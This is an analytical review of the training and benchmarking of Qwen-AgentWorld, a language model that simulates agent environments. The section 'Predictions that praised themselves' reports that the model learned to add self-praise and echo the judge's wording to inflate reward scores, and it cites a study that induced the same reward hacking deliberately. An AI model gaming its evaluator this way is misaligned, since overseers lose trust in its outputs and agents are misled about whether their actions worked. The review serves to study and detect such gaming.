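This set is tiny next to 10 million trajectories, but it may be enough to teach a way of working rather than new facts, which was its purpose. WebWorld had used only about 1,000 reasoning examples. Tool calls and software engineering together make up only 6% of the set, but the runs behind those examples are much longer than the rest, at about 25 turns on average, compared with 3 for web and search.

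Rejection sampling kept a query only if a general-purpose model could already answer it acceptably, so the set leaves out many of the turns that are hardest for such models. In web browsing, all three attempts failed on four in ten queries. The team had a much larger pool of 92,308 trajectories for reinforcement learning, which could train the model on harder cases.

### Prompts written by an automated loop

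The team gave each fine-tuning example one of ten system prompt templates, chosen at random, because a model that always trains with the same prompt may come to depend on its exact wording. The templates differed in how they explained the task and the rules of the environment, but the details of the run, such as its tools and control instruction, stayed the same.

The team used a method called autoresearch to produce the templates rather than writing them by hand. The method came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had used an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which made training 11% faster when applied to a somewhat larger model.

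In the Qwen team's version, an agent studies a sample of trajectories, looks for typical patterns and mistakes, and drafts a system prompt. The world model uses that prompt to predict observations from real runs that the team had set aside. A judge model scores the predictions against what the real environment returned. The agent reads the scores and the specific errors, revises the prompt and repeats the process.

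The team ran twelve ten-round searches in parallel, each for a different style of prompt, such as a short checklist or a prompt full of demonstrations. The resulting templates ranged from about 30 to about 1,100 lines, and human reviewers approved them all. Ten were used for supervised fine-tuning, one for continual pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, so the model started each stage with an unfamiliar prompt.

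### What the reasoning looks like

The team later studied 129 reasoning traces, each of which a model wrote before predicting one observation. The traces cover the four text domains almost equally, and the published examples come from the larger model. The traces come from curated demonstrations, so they show what the model can do but not how often it does it. The model had also already gone through reinforcement learning when it wrote them, so they can't show what fine-tuning alone achieved.

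The model's most visible habit was interrupting itself to recheck its reasoning. It did this with the word "Wait!" 1,347 times, or 10.4 times per prediction. The rate was 16.9 for terminals and 12.7 for tool calls, which implies an average of about 6 for search and software engineering. One software prediction contained 56 interruptions. Some interruptions corrected a fact, such as the format of an API's response. Others concerned what information the agent had access to at that point, or what the evaluator wanted.

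The team says this turns prediction into a search for an answer that satisfies all the constraints. The number of interruptions is weak evidence for that, because a model can write "Wait!" and then repeat the same conclusion, and the team didn't report how often an interruption corrected a wrong prediction. Interruptions about the evaluator are also a little worrying, because a model that reasons about how its output will be judged may produce what scores well instead of imitating the environment.

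The individual examples are more informative. In one terminal session, the agent runs `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. The command requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes the reply to a Python tool that formats it. To predict the output, the model reasons through six steps:

1. Node.js, the software that the server needs, isn't installed.
2. The server therefore never started.
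3. Nothing is listening on port 3000.
4. `curl` fails, but prints no error because of the `-s` option.
5. The Python tool receives empty input.
6. The tool reports that it can't read the input as JSON, a common data format.

The correct prediction depends on which packages are installed, which servers are running, what the command's options do and how Python words its error messages, all applied in the right order. A less accurate simulator might have printed a block of data or an error from `curl`, and either would look reasonable to a reader who hadn't followed the session.

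The model likewise counted the 53-byte file letter by letter. In another example, it gave identical files identical SHA-256 hashes. A hash is a long code calculated from a file's contents, and a language model can hardly compute one by reasoning in words. But it can apply the rule that identical files have identical hashes, which may be all an agent needs to check whether two files match.

When the model simulates a search engine, its prompt contains the answer the agent is looking for. When the agent searched for something unrelated, the model wrote in its reasoning that the topics didn't match and kept the answer out of the results. The team compares this to theory of mind, the ability to understand what someone else knows. The model may simply have been following instructions, since the search examples in its training included an explicit order not to leak the answer. Withholding the answer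 is still useful, because an agent that finds it in the first results doesn't learn to search.

The model can't predict the output of Python's random-number generator by reasoning, and noting that it can't calculate the values, as it does here, is better than a long, futile attempt. But the note is in the reasoning, which an agent working in the simulator doesn't see, so the agent couldn't tell the invented numbers from the carefully counted 53.

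## Rewarding a prediction that need not match word for word

After fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning to make the predictions more accurate. Comparing each prediction with the real output character by character, the simplest way to score it, would often give the worse of two predictions the higher score.

Suppose the agent has saved the number 8080 in a file called `port.txt`. It now starts a program in the background and displays the file. The real terminal prints the program's process number, 18204, followed by 8080. The process number depends on what else the machine has been running, so predicting 42731 is as good as predicting 18204. A prediction of 18204 and 8000 is worse than one of 42731 and 8080, even though it gets one digit wrong instead of five, because 8000 sends the agent to the wrong port.

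The Qwen team therefore divides terminal output into three types of content and sets a different standard for each.

| Type of content | Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Exact match | A file the agent wrote earlier, the result of a calculation |
| Already on the machine | Right format, plausible content | The version of an installed program, a file the agent hasn't opened before |
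| Runtime details | Right format, plausible range | Process numbers, timestamps, memory addresses |

For tool calls, live figures such as counts and measurements may vary within reason, but public names and error messages must match. For screens, the published criteria list details that affect the agent's next step, such as the active window, the typed text and any open dialog. A prediction that gets the main effect of the latest action wrong can score at most 2 out of 5 for factuality and quality, even if most of the screen is right. This discourages the model from copying the previous screen, which the team also tried to prevent when it cleaned the data.

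### From scores to training

The team trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an algorithm that Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), also at Qwen, had introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. The model writes several predictions for the same turn, and GSPO compares their rewards. If rᵢ is the reward for prediction i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

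For example, if four predictions receive rewards of 16, 18, 20 and 22, the mean is 19 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the predictions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all four receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

GSPO also limits how far the model can move in one round of updates. It calculates the ratio

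sᵢ = (pₙₑₓₜ(yᵢ) / pₒₗₐ(yᵢ))^(1/|yᵢ|)

where pₒₗₐ(yᵢ) is the probability of the whole text yᵢ under the model that wrote it, pₙₑₓₜ(yᵢ) is its probability under the model now in training, and |yᵢ| is its length in tokens. Once the ratio passes a small limit in the intended direction, that text no longer affects the update. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the upper limit was 1.0004. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this allows the whole text to become about 1.5 times as probable.

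An older algorithm, GRPO, calculates a separate ratio for every token. Zheng and colleagues argue that these ratios are noisy and that the noise builds up over long texts until training collapses. The problem is worse in a mixture of experts, because an update can change which experts process the same text. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of those experts changed with each update. GSPO's single ratio is steadier. However, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that GSPO learned almost equally well when the ratio was used only to enforce the limit and not to weight the updates. Most of GSPO's benefit therefore probably comes from the limit.

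### Five scores and a program

For the reward itself, a judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, the same ones that the team uses in its benchmark:

- Format: whether the layout follows the environment's conventions, such as the form of the shell prompt.
- Factuality: whether file contents, search results and other stated facts are correct.
- Consistency: whether the prediction agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
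- Realism: whether the behaviour, style and values resemble those of the real environment.
- Quality: whether the prediction includes everything important without padding.

The judge's reward is the sum of these scores. It ranges from 5 to 25, or is 0 if the judge fails to return valid scores.

Some examples also come with a rule-based verifier, a program that checks the prediction and returns pass or fail. A pass is worth 25 and a fail is worth 0. The team combines the judge's reward with the verifier's at a ratio of 9 to 1. It doesn't spell out the calculation, but the natural reading is a weighted sum:

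R = 0.9 × 5m + 0.1 × 25v

m is the mean of the five scores, and v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge gives the two predictions in the port example the scores below, and the verifier checks only the contents of `port.txt`.

| | 42731 and 8080 | 18204 and 8000 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 5 |
| Factuality | 5 | 2 |
| Consistency | 5 | 2 |
| Realism | 4 | 4 |
| Quality | 4 | 3 |
| Judge's reward | 23 | 16 |
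| Verifier's reward | 25 | 0 |
| Combined reward | 23.2 | 14.4 |

The prediction with the right port gets a much higher reward, mostly because of the judge's scores. The verifier adds at most 2.5 points to the combined reward, while each extra point from the judge adds 0.9. A trick that gains one undeserved point on each of three of the five dimensions therefore adds 2.7 points, slightly more than passing the verifier does.

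### What failed

The model often reads tens of thousands of tokens of history before making a prediction, while the predicted observation usually has a few hundred to a few thousand. Most of the computation therefore goes into reading the history. The team capped the history at 128,000 tokens, which excluded few trajectories.

Training had collapsed when the team took several exercises from each trajectory, so they limited it to one turn per trajectory. The team relates the collapse to the "Echo Trap", a pattern in agent training in which rewards become nearly identical and the model's behaviour deteriorates. Under GSPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which all the rewards are identical. The trajectories averaged 13.4 turns, so without the limit the pool could have supplied about 1.2 million exercises instead of 92,308.

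The team also tried two other rewards. In one, the judge received the real observation and two predictions, one from the model in training and one from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 if the judge found its prediction closer to the real observation, and 0 otherwise. Training was slow. A reward of 0 or 1 can't distinguish a slight improvement from a large one, and the judge's choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently.

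The other reward was a kind of Turing test, in which the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. It barely worked, because the judge rejected too many good predictions. When a prediction is identical to the real output, a judge that has to pick the real one can only guess, so it rejects the prediction about half the time. The reward signal therefore gets worse as the model improves. Five separate scores avoid this by giving partial credit and letting every good prediction score well. The team describes these failures but does not publish training curves for them.

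### Predictions that praised themselves

The five scores also had a weakness. During training, the model began to add praise for its own output to the predicted observations, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores. The model could learn this without seeing the instructions, because if one prediction in a group happens to contain a phrase that raises its score, GSPO makes that phrase more likely in later predictions.

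This kind of praise is hard to spot because real software prints similar messages. It is also more harmful in a simulator than in a chatbot's answer, because an agent would take it as a report that its action had worked. After many such reports, the agent might learn not to check.

The team took three measures against the problem:

- It included the rule-based verifiers in the reward, since praise has no effect on a program that checks for a specific result.
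- It told the judge to require an exact match for deterministic content, so that praise added there earns nothing.
- It extracted the predicted observation from the model's output and gave the judge only that part, never the reasoning before it.

The exact-match rule addresses the problem most directly, but it applies only where the output has one right answer. The verifiers cover only some of the examples and carry little weight. Hiding the reasoning also hides any praise written there, but the team found the praise in the observation itself, which this doesn't hide.

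The team doesn't report how many self-praising predictions there were before and after these measures, or any training run that left one of the measures out. The best indirect evidence of whether they worked comes from separate pass-or-fail tests of the finished models. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld passed more tests than the general Qwen3.5 model of the same size in six of the seven domains. In search, however, it passed 59.0% of the tests, against 63.5% for the general model, although the benchmark's judge scored it higher, at 37.8 against 30.8.

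A model that had learned to get high scores from judges could produce this pattern, but a milder explanation is that the model improved on facts and became worse at following instructions. The search tests check only whether it obeys control instructions and stays consistent, while the judge also scores the facts. In search, the smaller model did better than its general counterpart on both measures. The tests aren't fully independent of judges, because the team kept only tests whose results agreed with a judge's.

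In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the same problem to measure the damage. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer health questions, and added a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained self-praise. The total reward kept rising while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

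In a similar experiment on following instructions, self-praise became common only around step 478, so training can seem to be going well for a long time. The deliberate bonus was cruder than a real judge's bias, and the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much the problem affected Qwen-AgentWorld. But the experiment shows that a rising reward is no evidence that the problem is absent.

A judge's instructions can greatly change the scores it gives. *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded a trained model's answers with a prompt that told the judge to give no credit for mere claims of correctness and to quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A fall that large suggests that an ordinary judge can give a lot of undeserved credit, which makes the Qwen team's stricter instructions a sensible remedy.

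Another useful check is to grade the model throughout training with a second, stronger judge, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. If the training judge's scores rise and the stronger judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The Qwen team doesn't seem to have published such a comparison or named the model it used as the training judge.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a reward that doesn't need a judge model. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The closer the predicted text's embedding is to that of the real text, the higher the reward. The researchers found this less open to exploitation than a judge model. But an embedding may barely change when 8080 becomes 8000, so the method seems better suited to comparing general meaning than exact values.

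### Which scores improved, and when

The Qwen team tracked the smaller model's five scores over 440 steps of reinforcement learning. Factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 and consistency from 2.81 to 3.10, while quality rose by only 0.11. Format and quality scores reached 90% of their total gains within about 90 steps. Consistency and realism took about 250 steps, probably because it is easier to learn what a shell prompt looks like than to keep track of a long session.

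Factuality had the largest relative gain, at 11.3%, but it remained the lowest of the five scores throughout. The team takes the gain as a sign that the model became more accurate and not just neater, which is reasonable, although a judge produced these scores too. The final score is probably low because reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach facts. A reward indicates that a prediction was poor but doesn't supply the right answer. Some facts, such as the current contents of a website, are also impossible to work out from the history.

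The team illustrated finer improvements with one simulated search for the film *Big Eyes*. Between steps 100 and 200, the order of the sources became more natural and the snippets came closer to the real ones. The film's identifier in a web address also changed. The team counts this as greater realism and calls the earlier identifier synthetic, but it doesn't say whether the later one is real.

### Training on terminals alone

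To find out whether the model learns something general about environments, the team trained it with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions only, then tested it in all four text domains. Training started from the intermediate checkpoint, an internal version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that had been through general fine-tuning but no world-model training. The table compares the checkpoint's scores before and after 100 steps of this training with those of two finished models of the same size.

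| Domain | Intermediate checkpoint | After terminal-only training | General Qwen3.5 model | Full Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 47.6 | 65.6 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Tool calls (MCP) | 53.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 64.8 |

The model improved in all three domains left out of this training. In software engineering, it came within about two points of the full Qwen-AgentWorld. A terminal and a software project have much in common. A search engine is very different from both, yet the search score rose by 11.8 points.

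The team concludes that reinforcement learning strengthened general knowledge of how environments respond, how errors spread and how changes build up over several turns. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten steps, which is very little time to learn how search engines behave, especially from terminal sessions. At least part of the improvement may have come from learning habits that help in every domain, such as writing only the observation and giving it the right length, or from learning which outputs the judge scores highly. The team reports no experiment that would test this, such as training a model with a similar judge on a task unrelated to environments.

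The starting point also makes some of the gains look larger than they are. The intermediate checkpoint was much worse at simulating a terminal than the general Qwen3.5 model that Alibaba had released. After 100 steps of training on terminals, it was less than one point ahead of that model. Its lead was also under one point in tool calls, but 6 points in search and almost 16 in software engineering.

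### Did the model need to start in pretraining?

The terminal-only experiment added environment modelling post hoc and worked well, although Qwen justifies the word "native" by calling environment modelling "not a post-hoc add-on". Averaged over the four text domains, the intermediate checkpoint scored 39.6, the terminal-only model 50.3 and the full Qwen-AgentWorld 55.3. One hundred steps on one kind of environment closed about two thirds of the gap between the intermediate checkpoint and the full model.

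The early start might explain the remaining five points, but so might the full model's fine-tuning on reasoning examples or its reinforcement learning, which ran longer and covered all seven domains. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the team would have to train two models from the same base in the same way, except for leaving the environment records out of one model's continual pretraining. The team didn't publish such a comparison, or benchmark scores for the model after each of its three training stages.

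The training curves suggest that reinforcement learning added roughly 3 to 6 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale. The published gains on individual dimensions imply that the average of the five scores rose by between 0.17 and 0.24 during this stage. The full 35B model scores 8.7 points higher than the general Qwen3.5 model, so continual pretraining and fine-tuning together may account for the other 3 to 6 points. This estimate assumes that the team used the whole benchmark to track progress, which it doesn't state, and it can't separate the effect of continual pretraining from that of fine-tuning.

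Pretraining on environments should still help, because it used millions of trajectories instead of tens of thousands and gave the model the right answer for every token instead of a single score for the whole prediction. It should therefore be better than reinforcement learning at teaching facts, such as which fields a particular database returns. The terminal-only model narrowed its gap to the full model least in tool calls, where such details matter most. But the full model's lead there could also come from practicing tool calls during reinforcement learning.

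The team also argues for its approach by citing a finding that current agents make poor use of a world model when they can consult one as a tool. That finding is about how agents use predictions, so it has little bearing on when a model should learn to make them.

The intermediate checkpoint was not new to these environments either. Some of the team's trajectories came from the agent runs that Qwen uses to fine-tune its general models, so the checkpoint had probably already been trained on a great deal of terminal output. The terminal-only result therefore suggests that ordinary agent training may provide much of a model's early exposure to environments, even when the model never has to predict an observation. It doesn't show that a model can do without that exposure. The team's test of whether prediction training makes a model a better agent also started from the intermediate checkpoint,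 so it can't show whether pretraining on environments helps.

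## How closely the predictions match real environments

The Qwen team tested its finished models on AgentWorldBench, which contains 2,170 turns from recorded agent runs. A judge model compares each prediction with what the real environment returned.

The benchmark always takes the history from the recording, so it measures single predictions, not whether a simulation stays accurate when the model builds on its own earlier predictions.

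### Where the turns come from

The team had five agent models attempt tasks from nine benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, Tool Decathlon and OSWorld-Verified, and recorded how the real environments responded. In the four text domains, the agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the screen domains, the team added three Qwen models to vary the actions more. One of the nine benchmarks is an in-house software engineering benchmark, although the team says it used only established ones.

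The team took five turns from each text run: the first, the last and three random ones in between. The model has no history to imitate on the first turn and the most to keep track of on the last. For the screen domains, the team favoured harder turns, because the result of an action like typing a word into a box is easy to predict. It then kept a random half of all these turns.

Software engineering supplies 21.8% of the final set, search 21.1%, terminals 16.3% and tool calls 13.2%. Each of the three screen domains supplies 9.2%. Inputs average 12,900 tokens for a terminal turn and 59,300 for a tool call. Tool-call inputs are longer mostly because each one includes the full definitions of the available tools.

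### How the judge scores a prediction

The judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on each of the five dimensions used in the training reward: format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The judge's instructions differ by domain. In a terminal, for example, the path in the shell prompt has to change after the agent moves to another folder. On a screen, a prediction gets a low score for quality if it would lead an agent to take the wrong next action.

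The judge applies the same three standards as in training. A file the agent wrote has to match exactly, the contents of an unopened folder need only be plausible, and a download speed needs only the right units and a believable value.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reports that the official scoring program converts each of the five dimensions to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them. The program leaves out any turn that the judge fails to score. A result of 58 is an average score, not the percentage of predictions that were correct. A prediction with a perfect layout and one wrong number can still earn many of the points, even if the agent needed that number to be right.

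### Choosing the judge

The team used a kind of Turing test to choose the judge model and tune its instructions. After reading the history and the action, the judge saw one real observation and one from a world model, in random order, and had to pick the real one. A similar test had failed as a training reward, but it works better for comparing judges, since a judge that often notices small errors should also score predictions more accurately.

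The team then had Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 score the predictions of all 16 models in the comparison. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but they ranked the models in nearly the same order. All three gave their lowest scores for factuality. The team chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it had the highest average accuracy in the Turing test, though the team doesn't report the figure.

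The team measured the agreement between judges with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two judges. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three pairs of judges had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

These high correlations show that the judges broadly agree on which models are good and which are poor, but they might still disagree on which is best. If two judges agreed on everything except the order of the top two models, the correlation would be 0.997. If one judge ranked the other's top model fifth and kept the remaining models in the same order, it would still be 0.97. The team doesn't seem to have published the full scores from the other two judges.

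The team also reports no comparison with human ratings. Three judge models could all miss the same errors, such as a wrong digit in a long table. But using GPT-5.2 as a judge does not obviously favour Qwen, because a judge biased towards the style of its own company's models would favour GPT-5.4.

### The scores

The table gives scores for the two Qwen-AgentWorld models, the general Qwen3.5 models of the same sizes, and three of the strongest competitors. The highest score among all 16 models is in bold.

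| Domain | Qwen3.5 35B | AgentWorld 35B | Qwen3.5 397B | AgentWorld 397B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (MCP) | 57.9 | 64.8 | 68.3 | 68.2 | **70.1** | 69.9 | 54.9 |
| Search | 26.0 | 36.7 | 30.8 | **37.8** | 37.3 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Terminal | 46.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 57.5 | **59.2** |
| Software engineering | 47.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 | **68.5** | 66.3 | 64.6 | 64.1 |
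| Android | 53.2 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | **61.7** | 61.5 |
| Web | 47.1 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 51.4 | **54.7** |
| Desktop operating system | 56.3 | 65.9 | 60.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | **70.2** | 66.6 |
| Average | 47.73 | 56.39 | 54.74 | **58.71** | 58.25 | 57.80 | 56.59 |

The smaller model shows the clearest benefit from world-model training. It scores 8.7 points more than the general model of its size (18 points more in software engineering) and 1.7 points more than the general model with eleven times as many parameters. It also scores slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 (56.04) and well above the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (52.97).

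At the larger size, the average gain is 4.0 points, but there is no gain in tool calls. The general 397B model was already close to the best score there, so it had less room to improve.

The team's claim that this comparison isolates the effect of world-model training is a little too strong. Qwen built the smaller model from the pretrained base, not from the general-purpose version in the table, so the table doesn't compare the same model before and after that training. Still, general improvements alone are unlikely to explain the gains, since Alibaba's newer Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, which had no world-model training, scored only 50.81 and 52.42.

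### Does it "significantly outperform" frontier models?

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model has the highest average score, but it leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.46 points and comes first in two of the seven domains. The smaller model, the only one outsiders can download, scores below GPT-5.4 and both Claude Opus models. These results give limited support to the team's claim in the abstract that Qwen-AgentWorld "significantly outperforms existing frontier models", meaning the most capable models from the leading companies.

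The team reports no error bars or significance tests. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* compared several versions of a simulator on the benchmark's 354 terminal turns, and the standard errors of the differences were mostly around 0.9 points, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

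If the same variability applied in every domain, adjusted for the number of turns, the standard error of a lead in the overall average would be about 0.4 points, barely less than Qwen's lead of 0.46. The true error is probably higher, because predictions from two different models vary more than predictions from two versions of one simulator. There are also fewer independent tests than turns, since the 354 terminal turns come from only 76 runs.

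The size of the lead also depends on the averaging method. The team weights every domain equally, so 200 web turns count as much as 472 software turns. If every turn counted equally, the lead over GPT-5.4 would grow to about 0.9 points, because Qwen's two best domains are also the largest. Under the same rough assumptions, a lead of that size could be statistically significant, but it would still be small.

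A different score in one domain could change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15 points lower than the older Opus 4.6 in tool calls, and the team doesn't explain why. If it had matched Opus 4.6 there, it would have averaged 58.73, practically the same as Qwen's 58.71. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, two months before the paper.

The larger model matches the best general models of early 2026 at simulating environments. The smaller one, with 3 billion active parameters, comes within about two points of them, which is arguably more impressive.

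### A benchmark from the model's own developers

The team chose the benchmark's five dimensions, wrote the judge's instructions, and trained Qwen-AgentWorld to score well on those dimensions. The competing models had no such training, so some of Qwen-AgentWorld's advantage may come from having learned what a judge rewards, such as how much detail to include when the real file's contents are unknown.

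A reader commenting on the paper's Hugging Face page similarly argues that the choice of criteria can favour the behaviour the team trained, even when the reference outputs are real. The reader wrote the comment with help from Alibaba's Qwen3.7, and it misreads the scale by treating the scores as 50% to 60% fidelity.

The team has reasonable answers to parts of this criticism. The judge can check each prediction against what the real environment returned instead of relying on its own knowledge. This leaves less room for bias than asking it which answer looks better. Judges from three companies also produced similar rankings, so the results don't depend on one judge's preferences. But all three used the team's criteria, so those criteria could still favour Qwen.

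The team also took training data and benchmark tasks from separate sources, to stop the model from memorising the answers. The tasks are new, but they cover the same seven kinds of environment that the model trained on, so the team overstates the difference when it calls the benchmark "entirely out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything in training. Outsiders can't check for overlap because the training records aren't public.

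### What programs found when they checked the predictions

The team also tested the models with rule-based verifiers, starting from benchmark turns whose outcomes are predictable enough for a program to check. Some tests add a control instruction, such as requiring a command to fail because two software packages conflict. Others check whether the model returns an error when an agent tries something impossible, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The rest check whether the model's predictions reflect changes from earlier turns.

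| Model | Judge's score | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 72.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 70.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.04 | 67.57% |
| AgentWorld 397B | 58.71 | 67.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.57 | 66.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.97 | 62.73% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 54.74 | 60.04% |
| AgentWorld 35B | 56.39 | 57.28% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 47.73 | 48.21% |

The Qwen team's larger model ranks fourth in the team's table, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, although the team writes that it came second. On screens, the detailed results show it tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average of 72.3%, but the team says it beat every other frontier model except GPT-5.4.

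Both Qwen-AgentWorld models do worse on these checks than their judge scores suggest. The smaller one's judge score was slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but its pass rate on the checks was 10 percentage points lower. It also passed fewer checks than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the general 397B model, which both had lower judge scores. Training may have partly taught the models to produce answers that a judge scores highly, or it may have improved following instructions and remembering changes less than the other things the judge scores.

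The checks support the claim that world-model training helped. The pass rate rose by 9 percentage points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger. In software engineering, the larger model passed 60.3% of the checks and its general counterpart passed 44.2%. That 16-point gap is much larger than the four-point gap between their judge scores. Even in tool calls, where the judge scores showed no improvement, the pass rate was 5 points higher.

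On Android, the larger model passed 88.7% of the error checks, compared with 65.1% for the general model. However, it passed only 64.9% of the checks on earlier changes, compared with 73.8% for the general model. The smaller model shows the same pattern. The training may have made the models more likely to predict an error without making them better at tracking the phone's state.

These tests depend partly on the judge, and some categories have few cases. The percentages for remembering changes in software projects are consistent with a set of 63 cases. In a set that size, GPT-5.4's lead of almost 5 percentage points would be a difference of three cases.

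### Why search scores stay below 38

The best search score, 37.8, is little more than half the best score in tool calls. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because the history doesn't include what websites contain or how the search engine ranks them. A model can write believable reviews of a new phone, but it can't reliably predict which magazine the third result came from.

The scoring adds to the difficulty of predicting search results. For terminals, tool calls and software, the judge accepts plausible values for some details that the model couldn't have known. The published instructions for search don't include this allowance. Facts and sources in the real results have to match exactly, and leaving out a top-ranked result lowers the quality score. The judge penalises additional facts only if the real results clearly contradict them.

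The model loses points for failing to guess details it couldn't have known, though a training simulator may not need to get those details right. Its search and terminal scores also aren't directly comparable.

In search, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored only 1.1 points higher than the smaller one, although it can store far more facts. If training had mainly taught the models what is on the web, the gap would probably be wider. Training may have taught them more about the form of search results, such as how long a snippet is and which kinds of website come first.

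### What the screen scores leave out

Across the three screen domains, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld averages 59.7 and ranks fifth, behind both Claude Opus models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 leads with 61.1. The team attributes the gap to the other models' training on images, which may help a model predict what a screen will contain even when it writes only text. But Qwen3.5 is also a vision-language model, so image training can't fully explain the gap unless Qwen's was weaker or later text-only training undid some of its effect.

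The web scores of all 16 models are close together, between 46.5 and 54.7, and training added only about 2.4 points at either model size. Web pages are hard to predict partly for the same reason as search results, because the page behind a link often contains text that a model can't infer from the history.

A perfect score on a screen turn would mean that the model had reproduced the text description of the screen, which can leave out visual details. If an online shop's accessibility tree labels three photographs of jackets only as "image", a model could reproduce the tree exactly and still give an agent no way to find the red jacket. According to the Hugging Face comment, text also omits animations and display faults. These omissions matter a great deal for agents that work from screenshots, and less for agents that read the same kind of tree.

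### Later models and better scaffolding

The models in Qwen's comparison all date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In October, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* reported scores for two newer general models in four of the seven domains, using the official instructions and the same judge. The last row of the table shows one of those models with Trace2Env, a system the same researchers built.

| Model | Terminal | Software engineering | Android | Web | Average of the four |
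|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorld 397B | 57.73 | 68.49 | 60.20 | 50.98 | 59.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.76 | 65.87 | 62.80 | 54.23 | 59.67 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.65 | 63.50 | 57.25 | 52.50 | 58.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Trace2Env | 65.42 | 70.59 | 65.10 | 59.55 | 65.17 |

Without any help, GPT-5.6 Sol matches the larger Qwen-AgentWorld across these domains, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores less than a point lower. DeepSeek's terminal score is higher than any in Qwen's original comparison. Nobody seems to have published AgentWorldBench results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

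Trace2Env improves a simulator without training it. A model first turns recordings of the real environment into a reference book that lists possible actions, sample responses and inferred rules. During the simulation, the model looks up relevant entries and keeps a separate record of the current state, such as which files exist. A program checks each proposed change before adding it to the record.

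This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average by 5.5 points. In the terminal domain, the record-keeping and checks raised the score from 55.76 to 60.06 without the reference book. The reference book's recorded examples helped more than its inferred rules, which had no clear benefit without the examples. The results suggest that much of a general model's error comes from poorly organising what it has already read.

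The comparison with Qwen-AgentWorld isn't entirely fair because, for Android and software engineering, the researchers built the reference books from other runs in AgentWorldBench itself. They left the run being tested out of the book, but the recordings still came from the same sources as the test. For terminals and the web, they recorded their own runs, and Trace2Env still gained 5 to 10 points.

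### An independent test with a stricter standard

The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld did much worse on *GlobeBench*, which the company Patronus AI published in October 2026. The model solved 14.5% of 1,632 items and came 15th out of 20 models. GPT-6 Astra came first with 49.6%, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. Patronus sells its own world model, which came 19th with 5.2%, so the company doesn't seem to have designed the test to favor its product.

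Each item gives the model a history and a final action, and the researchers ran that action to get the correct answer. A program compares the prediction with the real result where it can, and a judge model handles the rest, such as a game outcome described in different words. Each prediction passes or fails as a whole, so a report with one wrong value out of 20 gets no credit, whereas AgentWorldBench would give it partial credit.

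This catches mistakes like one Qwen 3.8 Max made in a game. The player had already used up a limit, set eleven turns earlier, on how many things they could make. The model predicted that the player's next attempt would succeed, which looks reasonable from the last action alone, but the game blocked it.

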